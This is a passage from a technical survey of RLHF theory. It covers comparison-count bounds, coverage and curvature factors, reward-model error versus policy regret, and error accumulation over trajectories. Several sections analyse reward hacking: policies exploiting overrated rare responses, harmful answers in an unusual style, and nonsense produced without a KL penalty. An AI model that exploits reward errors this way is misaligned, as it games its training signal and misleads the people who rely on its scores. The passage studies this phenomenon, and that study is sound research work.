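$$J(\pi_{\text{target}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(M/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Poor coverage, a wide range of rewards and a rich class of reward functions all raise the bound, and more comparisons lower it. Solving for $N$ gives the number of comparisons that guarantees a regret of at most $\varepsilon$:

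$$N\approx\frac{C^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(M/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the target regret quadruples the number of comparisons. Take a squared coverage of 10, a logarithm of 100 and a target regret of 0.1, and ignore the constant. The result then depends only on the reward range:

| Reward range $R$ | How often the best response beats the worst | Curvature factor κ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
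| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 2.6 million |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 9.1 million |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 49 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 2.3 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 49 trillion |

A range of 5 is reasonable because it has to cover every response the policy could give, from the best answer to gibberish. But 2.3 billion comparisons is about 35,000 times the size of Stiennon's dataset and three million times the 700 comparisons used to train each of Christiano's simulated robots. At four seconds per comparison, roughly the pace of Christiano's contractors, the labeling would take over 1,200 years of full-time work. Accepting a regret of 0.5 would still require 90 million comparisons, and with fewer than about 900,000, the bound exceeds the greatest possible regret.

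InstructGPT's rankings were split into pairs for training. Zhu and colleagues analyse this practice, and the sample size in their bound is the number of rankings. By that count, InstructGPT had about 33,000 samples, fewer than the summarisation project. Its dataset looks larger if every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison.

Most of the 2.3 billion comes from the squared curvature factor, which multiplies the total by about 22,600. Without it, the formula gives 100,000 comparisons, a realistic size for a dataset. But the other inputs were optimistic. Zhu and colleagues treat the reward model as a fixed network with a trainable last layer, which for a large language model might have 4,000 features. Replacing the logarithm, which we set to 100, with 4,000 raises the requirement to 90 billion. A squared coverage of 10 is also optimistic for a policy that training has changed a lot. If the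 target policy is 10 nats from the reference policy, the largest ratio of their probabilities is at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Coverage can be far better than this ratio suggests when the reward functions are simple, as with the action $a_4$ that nobody compared, but the coverage for a real reward model is unknown.

A better proof could not remove these other factors. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any learning method, there is a problem with $d$ features and coverage $C$ on which the regret is at least a constant times $C\sqrt{d/N}$. Zhan and colleagues prove a related lower bound for trajectories. If RLHF does much better than this in practice, the problems must be easier than the worst case in these respects. However, the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues does not include the exponential curvature factor, so it does not settle whether that factor reflects a real difficulty.

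The $1/\sqrt N$ rate can also be far too pessimistic for a particular problem. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, for a fixed model class and comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the expected regret of the plain method falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Halving the regret then takes a fixed number of extra comparisons instead of quadrupling the total. The constants depend on the model class, so the result does not give a usable bound for a large network. Wu and colleagues also obtain faster rates when regret includes the KL penalty.

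### Why the reward range matters so much

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one response beats another 99.3% of the time, the reward gap between them is 5. If it wins 99.8% of the time, the gap is about 6.2. Almost every label is the same in both cases, so only the rare labels that favor the weaker response help distinguish the two gaps. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons when the responses are equally good, about 15,000 when the gap is 5, and about 2.2 million when it is 10.

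These numbers grow in proportion to $\kappa$, while the theorem's bound grows with $\kappa^2$. The proof allows the same error in every predicted probability, but when one side almost always wins, the observed frequency varies very little from sample to sample. For a single pair, accounting for this removes one of the two factors of $\kappa$. If the same saving held in general, the 2.3 billion comparisons would become 15 million. But the saving depends on labelers almost never making mistakes on clear cases. Under Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, estimating a gap of 5 takes almost 150,000 comparisons, because the random answers outnumber the genuine upsets.

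The theorem also applies the worst conversion rate to every pair, although few pairs that labelers see are so one-sided. Ouyang's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would mean a gap of about 1.63 if all pairs were equally hard. At that gap the curvature factor is 7.3, and the formula gives 5.3 million comparisons, which is still too many but about 400 times fewer than before. A theorem can't simply use the typical gap, because it must also rule out reward functions that are wrong about the few pairs with large gaps.

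Nearly all existing results for RLHF contain an exponential factor of this kind, according to *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025). It weakens the bounds especially in tasks with many steps. If rewards add up over a trajectory, the range of total reward can grow in proportion to the horizon, and $\kappa$ then grows exponentially with the horizon. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by asking labelers to compare single actions, assuming that labelers judge each action by how good the outcome would be if the system acted optimally afterwards. The relevant range is then how much reward one bad action can lose, which is often much smaller. Christiano's clips of one or two seconds probably helped in a similar way, since little reward can accumulate in that time.

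*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor by choosing which responses to compare. Suppose the best response has a reward of 10 and another has a reward of 8. When each is compared with a third response whose reward is 0, the best response loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 3,000, so seeing any difference between them takes thousands of labels. If the third response has a reward of 7.5 instead, they lose 8% and 38% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough.

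No good opponent is available at the start, so Chen and colleagues work in rounds. In the first round, they compare the policy's responses with the reference policy's and train the policy until it wins almost as often as the best policy would. If the reference policy is poor, the trained policy may still be far from optimal, but its reward will exceed the reference policy's by at least a fixed amount. The trained policy then becomes the opponent for the next round. After about $R$ rounds, the opponent is good enough that the remaining differences in reward can be detected from win rates. A bonus during training also encourages the policy to try responses that might have a high win rate.

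Their bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to $R^7/\varepsilon^2$. This is an important theoretical result because earlier researchers had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable, but it helps little at moderate reward ranges. At a range of 5, $R^7$ is about 78,000, while $\kappa^2$ is about 22,600. Above a range of about 6.6, $R^7$ is the smaller factor, and at 10 it is about 50 times smaller. The main proof also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features. The method needs new labels throughout training, so the bound cannot explain the success of policies trained on fixed datasets.

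Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model in place of human labelers. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two existing methods. Another experiment varied only the choice of opponent. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate over the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when both responses came from the latest policy, and from 86.8% to 89.4% when one response always came from the starting model. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small.

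*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same idea, gradually restricting its queries to closely matched options, which removes the dependence on $\kappa$. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work takes another approach, measuring regret in win rates instead of rewards. This avoids converting win rates into rewards, but a small shortfall in win rate may correspond to a large shortfall in reward.

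Standard practice avoids many lopsided comparisons. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses to the same prompt, and Christiano's contractors compared clips from a policy that was improving as they worked. The curvature factor therefore probably exaggerates the need for data more than any other part of the bound.

### What the guarantees assume

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, almost all theoretical work on RLHF assumes that rewards are bounded and that the class of models being fitted contains the true reward function. If the second assumption fails, more data may not eliminate the error. Nika and colleagues study linear reward functions and find that when none matches the true reward exactly, the regret bound for RLHF gains a constant term that more comparisons don't remove. Zhu and colleagues extend their own analysis to nonlinear reward functions, but the resulting bound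 on the estimation error includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data. They leave open the problem of removing it. Zhan and colleagues avoid that term by assuming that the class contains the true reward function and that the developer can find the best fit.

The theorems also assume that labelers follow a known formula. Zhan and colleagues allow alternatives to the logistic curve, but the developer must know which curve is right, and the chance of preferring one response must depend only on the difference in true reward. Labelers violate this last assumption if they favor longer summaries for their length. The reward function fitted by maximum likelihood then includes length, and the set of reward functions that fit the data may exclude the true one. Pessimism then gives no protection, because the least favorable function in the set also rewards length. The theorems also assume that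 comparisons are independent, but overlapping pairs from one ranking are not.

Finally, most of the bounds assume exact optimisation, both in fitting the reward function and in finding the best policy for it. Nika and colleagues also analyse approximate training of linear reward functions with simple policies, and find that it adds error terms that shrink exponentially with the number of training steps. One term is multiplied by only $1-1/N$ at each step, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so the number of steps must grow with $N$. No such result covers training a large neural network with PPO, and in practice stopping early may even help.

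The bounds can therefore overstate how much data is needed, and meeting them doesn't ensure a good policy. A team that treated 2.3 billion comparisons as a requirement would never have trained InstructGPT. Even with that many comparisons, if the raters favored long answers, the reward model could learn their preferences almost perfectly with no guarantee that the resulting policy would be good.

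## Why a small average reward error can still produce a bad policy

Even with unbiased raters and enough comparisons to make the reward model accurate on average, the trained policy can be worthless, because that average depends on which responses are included.

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Data error is the reward model's error averaged over the kind of responses labelers compared. Policy error is its error averaged over the responses the trained policy produces. Regret, as before, is the true reward lost relative to a benchmark policy. Fitting the reward model reduces data error, which developers can estimate from held-out comparisons. To estimate policy error, they need new judgements of the trained policy's responses. To measure regret, they also need to know how well the benchmark policy performs.

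Low policy error doesn't ensure low regret, because the reward model may score the benchmark policy too low. Large errors can also be harmless. For example, a reward model that doubles every reward has a large error by either measure, but the policy that maximises its score also maximises the true reward.

### One overrated response

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 5, and the reward model is exact except on one response, W, which has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 10. The squared error on W is 100. The reference policy produces W once in 10,000 tries, so the mean squared error on the reference policy's data is 100/10,000, or 0.01. An optimiser that can choose any policy will choose one that always produces W, because no other response has a learned reward above 5. The reward model's mean squared error on that policy's output is 100, and the policy's regret is 5, the worst possible.

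The mistake would barely show up in the usual checks. W appears in about one comparison in 5,000, so misjudging it lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the true rewards of the reference policy's responses have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with the learned rewards is 0.995. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes the arbitrary constants in a reward model by subtracting the average reward of the reference policy's responses to each prompt before measuring the error. That doesn't make the mistake easier to detect here, because it only lowers the mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.009999.

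Making W rarer reduces the data error without reducing the regret. The last column below gives the number of comparisons that would include W, on average, in a dataset the size of Stiennon's:

| Chance that the reference policy produces W | Mean squared data error | Mean squared policy error | Regret | Comparisons with W, out of 64,832 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 130 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
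| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 5 | 0.13 |

With 13 comparisons, most of which W would lose, maximum likelihood fitting would probably correct W's score. If W's probability were one in a million, about 88% of such datasets would not include it, and in those datasets its score would depend entirely on how the reward model generalises from other responses.

A standard inequality links data error to policy error. Write $e(y)$ for the reward model's error on response $y$. For any policy $\pi$,

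$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|e(y)|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]},\qquad \rho=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The factor $\rho$ is an average version of the coverage ratio. For the policy that always answers W, $\rho$ is 10,000 and the bound is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.01}=10$, which equals the error on W. So the inequality can't be tightened in general.

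A more cautious algorithm would not solve the problem either. If it avoided rare responses, it would avoid W when W is worthless, but it would do badly if W really were worth 10, and the learned rewards are identical in the two cases. Any algorithm that answers W with probability $q$ loses $5q$ on average when W is worthless and $5(1-q)$ when W is worth 10, so it must lose at least 2.5 in one of the two cases. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version for algorithms that use only the reference policy and the learned reward. For any such algorithm and any attainable $\rho$ of at least 16, there is a problem on which its regret relative to a benchmark policy, whose own ratio is at most $\rho$, is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{\rho\times\text{mean squared data error}}$. With the numbers above, this bound is also 2.5.

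### Which data distributions are safe

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask which data distributions rule out this kind of failure. They measure data error as the mean absolute error divided by the range of true rewards, and they scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a given error level $\varepsilon$ and regret level $L$, they call a data distribution safe if every reward function with data error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads only to policies with regret below $L$. A single reward function that fails this test makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. In the W example, the scaled data error is 0.0002 and the scaled regret is 1.

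Their first theorem is encouraging. If the data give every action in every state some probability, then for any $L$ above zero there is an error level low enough to make the distribution safe. The average error can then approach zero only if the error approaches zero everywhere, and eventually any policy that is optimal for the learned reward is also good under the true one. Fluri and colleagues show that it is enough to have

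$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of }J}{\text{range of }r}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the probability of state $s$ and action $a$ in the data, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives less weight to later rewards. This threshold is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible. With one step and one prompt, it is about 0.71 times $L$ times the probability of the rarest response. Keeping the scaled regret below 0.1 in the W example would require an error below 0.000007, about 28 times smaller than the actual one.

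Language models roughly meet the premise, since they give every response some probability unless developers discard unlikely tokens when sampling. But the error threshold is too small to be practical. There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and the error would have to be even smaller. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a number that small.

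Developers have to work with whatever error their reward model has. For a fixed error level $\varepsilon$, Fluri and colleagues prove that the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and uses only states and actions whose total probability in the data is below $\varepsilon$. A learned reward function could give those states and actions the maximum value of the true reward and be exact everywhere else. No policy would then score higher than the bad one. The average error would still be below $\varepsilon$, because the scaled error is at most 1 on those states and actions and zero elsewhere.

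Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Labelers see many harmful answers and rate them low, but they see few or none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could overrate harmful answers in that style with almost no effect on its average error on the data, and the policy could learn to give them. Many styles of harmful answer are rare in the data for real chatbots too, because a harmful answer can be written in countless ways. It is much less clear that a network would learn to recognise harmful answers in every style except one.

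Collecting more examples of the rare style doesn't necessarily help. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that have no states and actions in common, every data distribution is unsafe. At an error level of 1%, a hundred harmful styles are enough, because their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one must have a probability of 1% or less. This result fixes the error level in advance, so it is compatible with the encouraging theorem, in which the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest action.

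Fluri and colleagues also show that, without a penalty, a distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities, so a mixture of two safe distributions is also safe. But working out the inequalities requires the true reward function, so a developer can't use them to check a real dataset.

### What a penalty changes

The KL penalty penalizes switching to a rare response like W. Fluri's group proves that, with a penalty of this kind, a low enough error on the data guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. The result requires that the data give every state and action some probability, and that the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty. Both conditions are reasonable for a language model, but the theorem guarantees only an improvement on the reference policy, and the error it requires could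 be arbitrarily small.

The negative results also hold with a penalty. Consider​ing a policy that does as badly as possible and always picks the same action in a given state, the data are unsafe if the states and actions it uses have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/(1+C)$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem, the penalty and $L$. Without a penalty, a probability below $\varepsilon$ was enough. The bound is stricter with a penalty because the learned reward must be high enough to outweigh it, and a larger overestimate has to be rarer to keep the average error low. The worst actions are probably rare in data from a reference policy that already behaves fairly well, but it is hard to tell whether they are rare enough because $C$ depends on the true reward.

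Another theorem covers RLHF itself, with the KL penalty included and each response treated as one action. It measures data error by how well the reward model predicts labelers' choices. If every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to produce, then some reward function predicts those choices almost perfectly but leads to a policy with regret of at least $L$, whatever mix of prompts the developer uses. The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why. For a response with reference probability $p$ to become common despite the penalty, its learned reward must be roughly $\beta\log(1/p)$ above the rest. Reducing $p$ from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the overestimate needed, while labelers see the response a million times less often.

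Fluri and colleagues expect language models to meet the premise, because these models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses. That seems right, since every prompt will have some gibberish response that is rare enough. But the definition of safety sets no upper limit on learned rewards, and a real reward model may never score gibberish as highly as the argument requires.

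### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard. It calls a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time has an expected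 proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies leaves room to adjust every probability slightly, and the true reward distinguishes between some of those policies, then an unhackable proxy must either rank them all exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. This is because a policy's average reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. A small change of policy shifts those weights. Unless the resulting changes in average proxy reward and average true reward are always in the same proportion, some shift raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also leave room for small adjustments.

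Responses A, B and C from earlier have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 1.9, the reward model ranks all three correctly and has only one small error. But a policy that always answers B has a true average of 1 and a learned average of 1, while a policy that answers C 51% of the time and A 49% of the time has a true average of 1.02 and a learned average of 0.97. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Choosing the wrong one lowers the average true reward by 0.02, and the policy that maximises the learned reward still always answers C, which is the best response.

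If only finitely many policies are available, some unhackable proxy ranks them differently from the true reward, unless the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem, which missed this exception. The theorem gives developers little reassurance, because it doesn't show that any particular reward model is unhackable. For deterministic policies, a reward model is hackable if it ranks just two responses to one prompt in the wrong order.

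Hackability is therefore too common to predict which reward models will fail, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, even if training would never find it. Their example is a dishwashing robot that might have solved climate change instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers proxies that correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the reward model that overrates W is hackable and the one that scores C at 1.9 is not.

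### How often training finds the bad cases

All these negative theorems are existence results. They prove that some reward function fits the data but leads to a bad policy, or that some pair of policies is ranked wrongly. They don't give the probability that a network fitted to real comparisons will learn that reward function, or that a training run of ordinary length will find the bad policy. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect that reward learning, like deep learning in general, will often do better than its worst case.

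Isolated errors like the one on W are probably uncommon. A network scores a response using features that many other responses share, so a harmful answer in an unusual format should still score low. An algorithm such as PPO also learns only from responses that the policy writes. If a policy wrote one response to each of Rufus-Air's 75,815 prompts, with a one-in-a-million chance of producing W each time, it would have about a 7% chance of writing W at least once.

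Best-of-N sampling is more likely to return W as N grows. If the reference policy produces W once in 10,000 tries, W appears among 16 samples 0.16% of the time and among 10,000 samples 63% of the time. The reward model selects it whenever it appears. According to Huang, Block and colleagues, the worst-case regret of best-of-N sampling grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$.

But shared features can also spread an error. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that reward models trained on correct labels can rely on unexpected features and generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs. A policy can exploit that kind of error without finding one particular response. The paper also reports that language models trained without a KL penalty often learn to produce nonsense. Much like W, nonsense is very rare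 in the data and worthless to users, so the bad case is evidently a practical problem when training is unrestricted.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues estimated how often optimising an imperfect proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small grid worlds, trees and random environments, and made proxies by blending the true reward with another randomly drawn reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure includes falls of any size. The proxies were also not fitted to data, so their errors did not tend to be larger on rare behaviour, as a reward model's may be. The study therefore supports the view that failure is far from universal, but the rate can't be applied to RLHF.

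Karwowski and colleagues also measured how much reward is lost by guarding against the worst case. They stopped training once more of it could have lowered any true reward within a known distance of the proxy. This prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, so in most cases training could safely have continued.

Repeating the whole procedure many times would give better evidence that bad cases are rare. Researchers could fix a known true reward, then for each run collect fresh comparisons, fit a new reward model and train a policy against it. They would record how often regret is high among reward models with similar data error. If 300 independent runs produced no failures, the failure rate in that setting would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The experiments described so far involved far too few training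 runs to show this. Researchers could also leave one style of response out of the comparisons and check whether the reward model overrates it, or search for the highest-scoring responses and ask people to judge them.

Even a low failure rate may be too high for a system that can cause real harm. Fluri and colleagues argue that such a system should come with some minimal guarantee, and they regard their theorems as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They suggest that rare responses that the reward model overrates may help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers it should refuse. An attacker searches for the prompts that work, so their rarity in normal use offers little protection. The link between jailbreaks and reward error is unproven, however, and Casper and colleagues point out that a policy can behave badly after deployment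 even if every reward it received in training was correct.

Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. This replaces a guarantee about the reward model with a test of the policy, but the test needs many prompts if failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails on fewer than one prompt in a million, testers would need about three million randomly chosen prompts without a failure. Even then, the result would not apply to prompts chosen by an attacker.

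## How reward errors add up over the steps of a trajectory

Most of the examples so far treat a response as a single action. A walking robot takes hundreds of actions in a row, and its reward model can misjudge every one of them. For a fixed policy, these errors only add up. If they compounded instead, a tiny error per step could make the learned reward of a long trajectory meaningless.

The total reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards at its steps, so the error in a policy's average total is

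$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s_h,a_h)-\hat r(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$. Suppose the reward model's average error at each step is at most $e$ on the states and actions that the policy visits. The total is then off by at most $He$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the steps have weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$, which sum to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound becomes $e/(1-\gamma)$. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, prove the same bound for a policy's Q-function, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards.

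If the errors over 100 steps average 0.01 in size, the total is off by at most 1.0, and it reaches 1.0 only if every error has the same sign. If the signs are random and independent, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by about $0.01\times\sqrt{100}=0.1$. Systematic biases, such as a preference for length, push errors towards the same sign. Even then, the error doesn't grow as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. If each step can earn up to 1, then 100 steps can earn up to 100, and an error of 1.0 is still 1% of that.

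Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 for their simulated robots and 0.99 for Atari games, so the bound would multiply the error per step by 200 for the robots and 100 for the games. Regret compares two policies, so its bound is twice as large if both have the same error per step. A reward model that gives one score to a whole response has only one error per response, regardless of its length. The additive bound therefore matters most for robots, games and reward models that score each step of an argument.

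### Why an imitator's mistakes can compound

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, without using a reward. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy's regret can grow with the square of the horizon, because its actions determine which states it sees next. One wrong action can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the policy has no example to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

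Suppose a robot is crossing a narrow beam and has a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step. One wrong action makes it fall off, and it can't climb back. Over 100 steps it will lose 37 steps on average. If it could get back on at once, it would lose only one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the general bound as the smaller of $H$ and $\epsilon H^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance of a wrong action on the expert's states and each step is worth at most 1. The table compares the robot with a reward model whose average error per step is 0.01:

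| Horizon | Reward error, same sign | Reward error, random signs | Steps the robot loses | Imitation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 901 | 1,000 |

A reward model only scores what the policy does. If it gives the wrong score at step 3, a fixed policy still arrives in the same state at step 4.

The contrast is partly due to where each bound measures the error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider an imitator with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself. If one mistake reduces total reward by at most $u$ when the expert takes over afterwards, the imitator's total reward is at most $uH\epsilon$ below the expert's. This bound grows linearly in $H$ when the expert can recover within a few steps, but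 on the beam $u$ can be as large as $H$. The additive bound on reward error also measures error on the policy's own states, but it needs no assumption about recovery.

Squared growth is also less common than the older theory suggested. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) train the imitator to maximise the log probability of the expert's actions and analyse its behaviour over whole trajectories instead of one step at a time. A trajectory that departs from the expert's can lose at most its entire reward. For a given number of expert trajectories, the lost reward therefore grows only in proportion to the horizon if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the imitator uses the same parameters at every step. Squared growth can return if the expert acts partly at random or the developer fits a separate policy for each step. In experiments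 with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, longer horizons did not increase the lost reward when rewards were on a common scale.

Reward errors become harmful when training optimises the policy against them, as with the overrated response W. In a task with many steps, a wrong score can also lead the policy to an action that changes all the states that follow. Suppose the reward model overrates standing still in one corner of a room by 1 per step. A policy that spends one step in 10,000 there has an average error of 0.0001 per step, so its total over 100 steps is off by only 0.01 on average. But training may produce a policy that walks to the corner and stays there, which the reward model will overrate by nearly 100. Optimisation has raised the average error per step from 0.0001 to almost 1, and summing over 100 steps multiplies that error by 100.

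Errors can also accumulate for a fixed policy if the reward model has to guess the state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, give the example of a chatbot that sees a user's text and clicks but not the user's goals. It infers those goals with an imperfect model, and each guess builds on the previous one, so mistakes can carry over and distort the learned reward. The average error in the guesses stays below $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error that the model adds at each step, where $\alpha$ must be less than 1. At $\alpha=0.9$, the multiple is 10. Keeping $\alpha$ below 1 can be hard. If two hidden states almost never produce the same observation, the chances of what happens next must overlap by about 75% or more, whichever state the system is in now. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so errors may stay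 bounded even when $\alpha$ is 1 or more.

### What a label on a whole trajectory leaves open

The additive bound assumes a small error at each step, but comparisons of whole trajectories test only their total rewards. A reward model can therefore overrate one step and underrate another without contradicting any label.

In an example task with two steps, the policy first chooses a or b, then c or d. Every trajectory in the data is either a then c or b then d.

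| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The learned and true totals match for both trajectories in the data, at 1 for a then c and 0.8 for b then d. But the policy can also choose b then c, which has the highest learned total, 1.8, and a true total of 0. The best trajectory is a then d, with a true total of 1.8 and a learned total of 0. A policy that maximizes the learned total therefore has the largest possible regret, 1.8.

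Adding some trajectories of a then d to the data would solve the problem. To get all three totals right, the reward model would have to make the same error on a and b, and the opposite error on c and d. Those errors also cancel in b then c, so the reward model would score every trajectory correctly. Errors that cancel in the data can affect other trajectories only where the same steps keep appearing together in the data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove more generally that good coverage of single steps is enough to keep these errors small.

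Shorter clips leave less room for errors to cancel, and a comparison of two single steps leaves none. Even so, single steps worked much worse in practice. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues normally compared clips of 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. When they trained policies on comparisons of single steps instead, using 700 labels from a program that knew the true reward, they estimated that they would need significantly more comparisons to match the clips. One likely reason is that each label on a clip carries some information about every step in it. Human confusion can't be the reason, because a program supplied the labels.

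People also need time to work out what is happening in a clip, which is a practical reason to avoid very short ones. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so Christiano's group chose the shortest length at which judging time was still roughly proportional. For these tasks, errors that cancel within a clip seem to have mattered less than getting enough information from each label.

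The group also tried training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, which the program supplied in place of a preference. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, where the group had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

Clips usually started from different states, so a rater could easily credit a clip for a good position that the policy had reached before the clip began. Contractors were therefore told to judge only what happened in the clip and, for Atari, to ignore how the system had got into its situation or how many lives it had left.

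A rater might also give more weight to the end of a clip, so the labels no longer reflect a plain sum of the rewards. Cheng and colleagues simulated such raters with clips of 50 steps. PEBBLE, an existing method for learning from preferences, scored an average of 763 on a walking task with these raters and 877 with perfect ones. Its results barely changed on two other tasks and improved on a fourth. Each average covers only five runs, and results varied so much between runs that even the drop on the walking task could be due to chance.

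### Feedback on individual steps

In mathematics, developers can label each step of a written solution (process supervision) instead of only its final answer (outcome supervision).

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues distinguished errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning. Labeling only the final answer was an efficient way to get correct answers, but getting correct reasoning as well required labels on each step, or an approximation of them. Errors can cancel here too, since two mistakes in a solution can still lead to the right answer.

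Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with PRM800K, a large set of human labels on the steps of solutions. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that their step-trained reward model reached 78.2% accuracy on the MATH test of competition problems, and describes this as far better than outcome-only approaches. Lightman's team used the reward model for best-of-N sampling, which tests it less severely than training a policy on its scores would.

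Expert labels are expensive, so many later projects derive step labels from outcomes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method of sampling several continuations from a partial solution and recording the share that reach the right answer. With 16 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, this estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Even without sampling noise, it can be misleading, because a wrong step scores well if the model usually corrects it later, and a correct step scores badly if the model can't finish the solution.

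Results since then have been mixed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing step-level reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in MATH and the school-level test GSM8K. They also did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that how researchers generate and label the data can distort their conclusions about reasoning quality.

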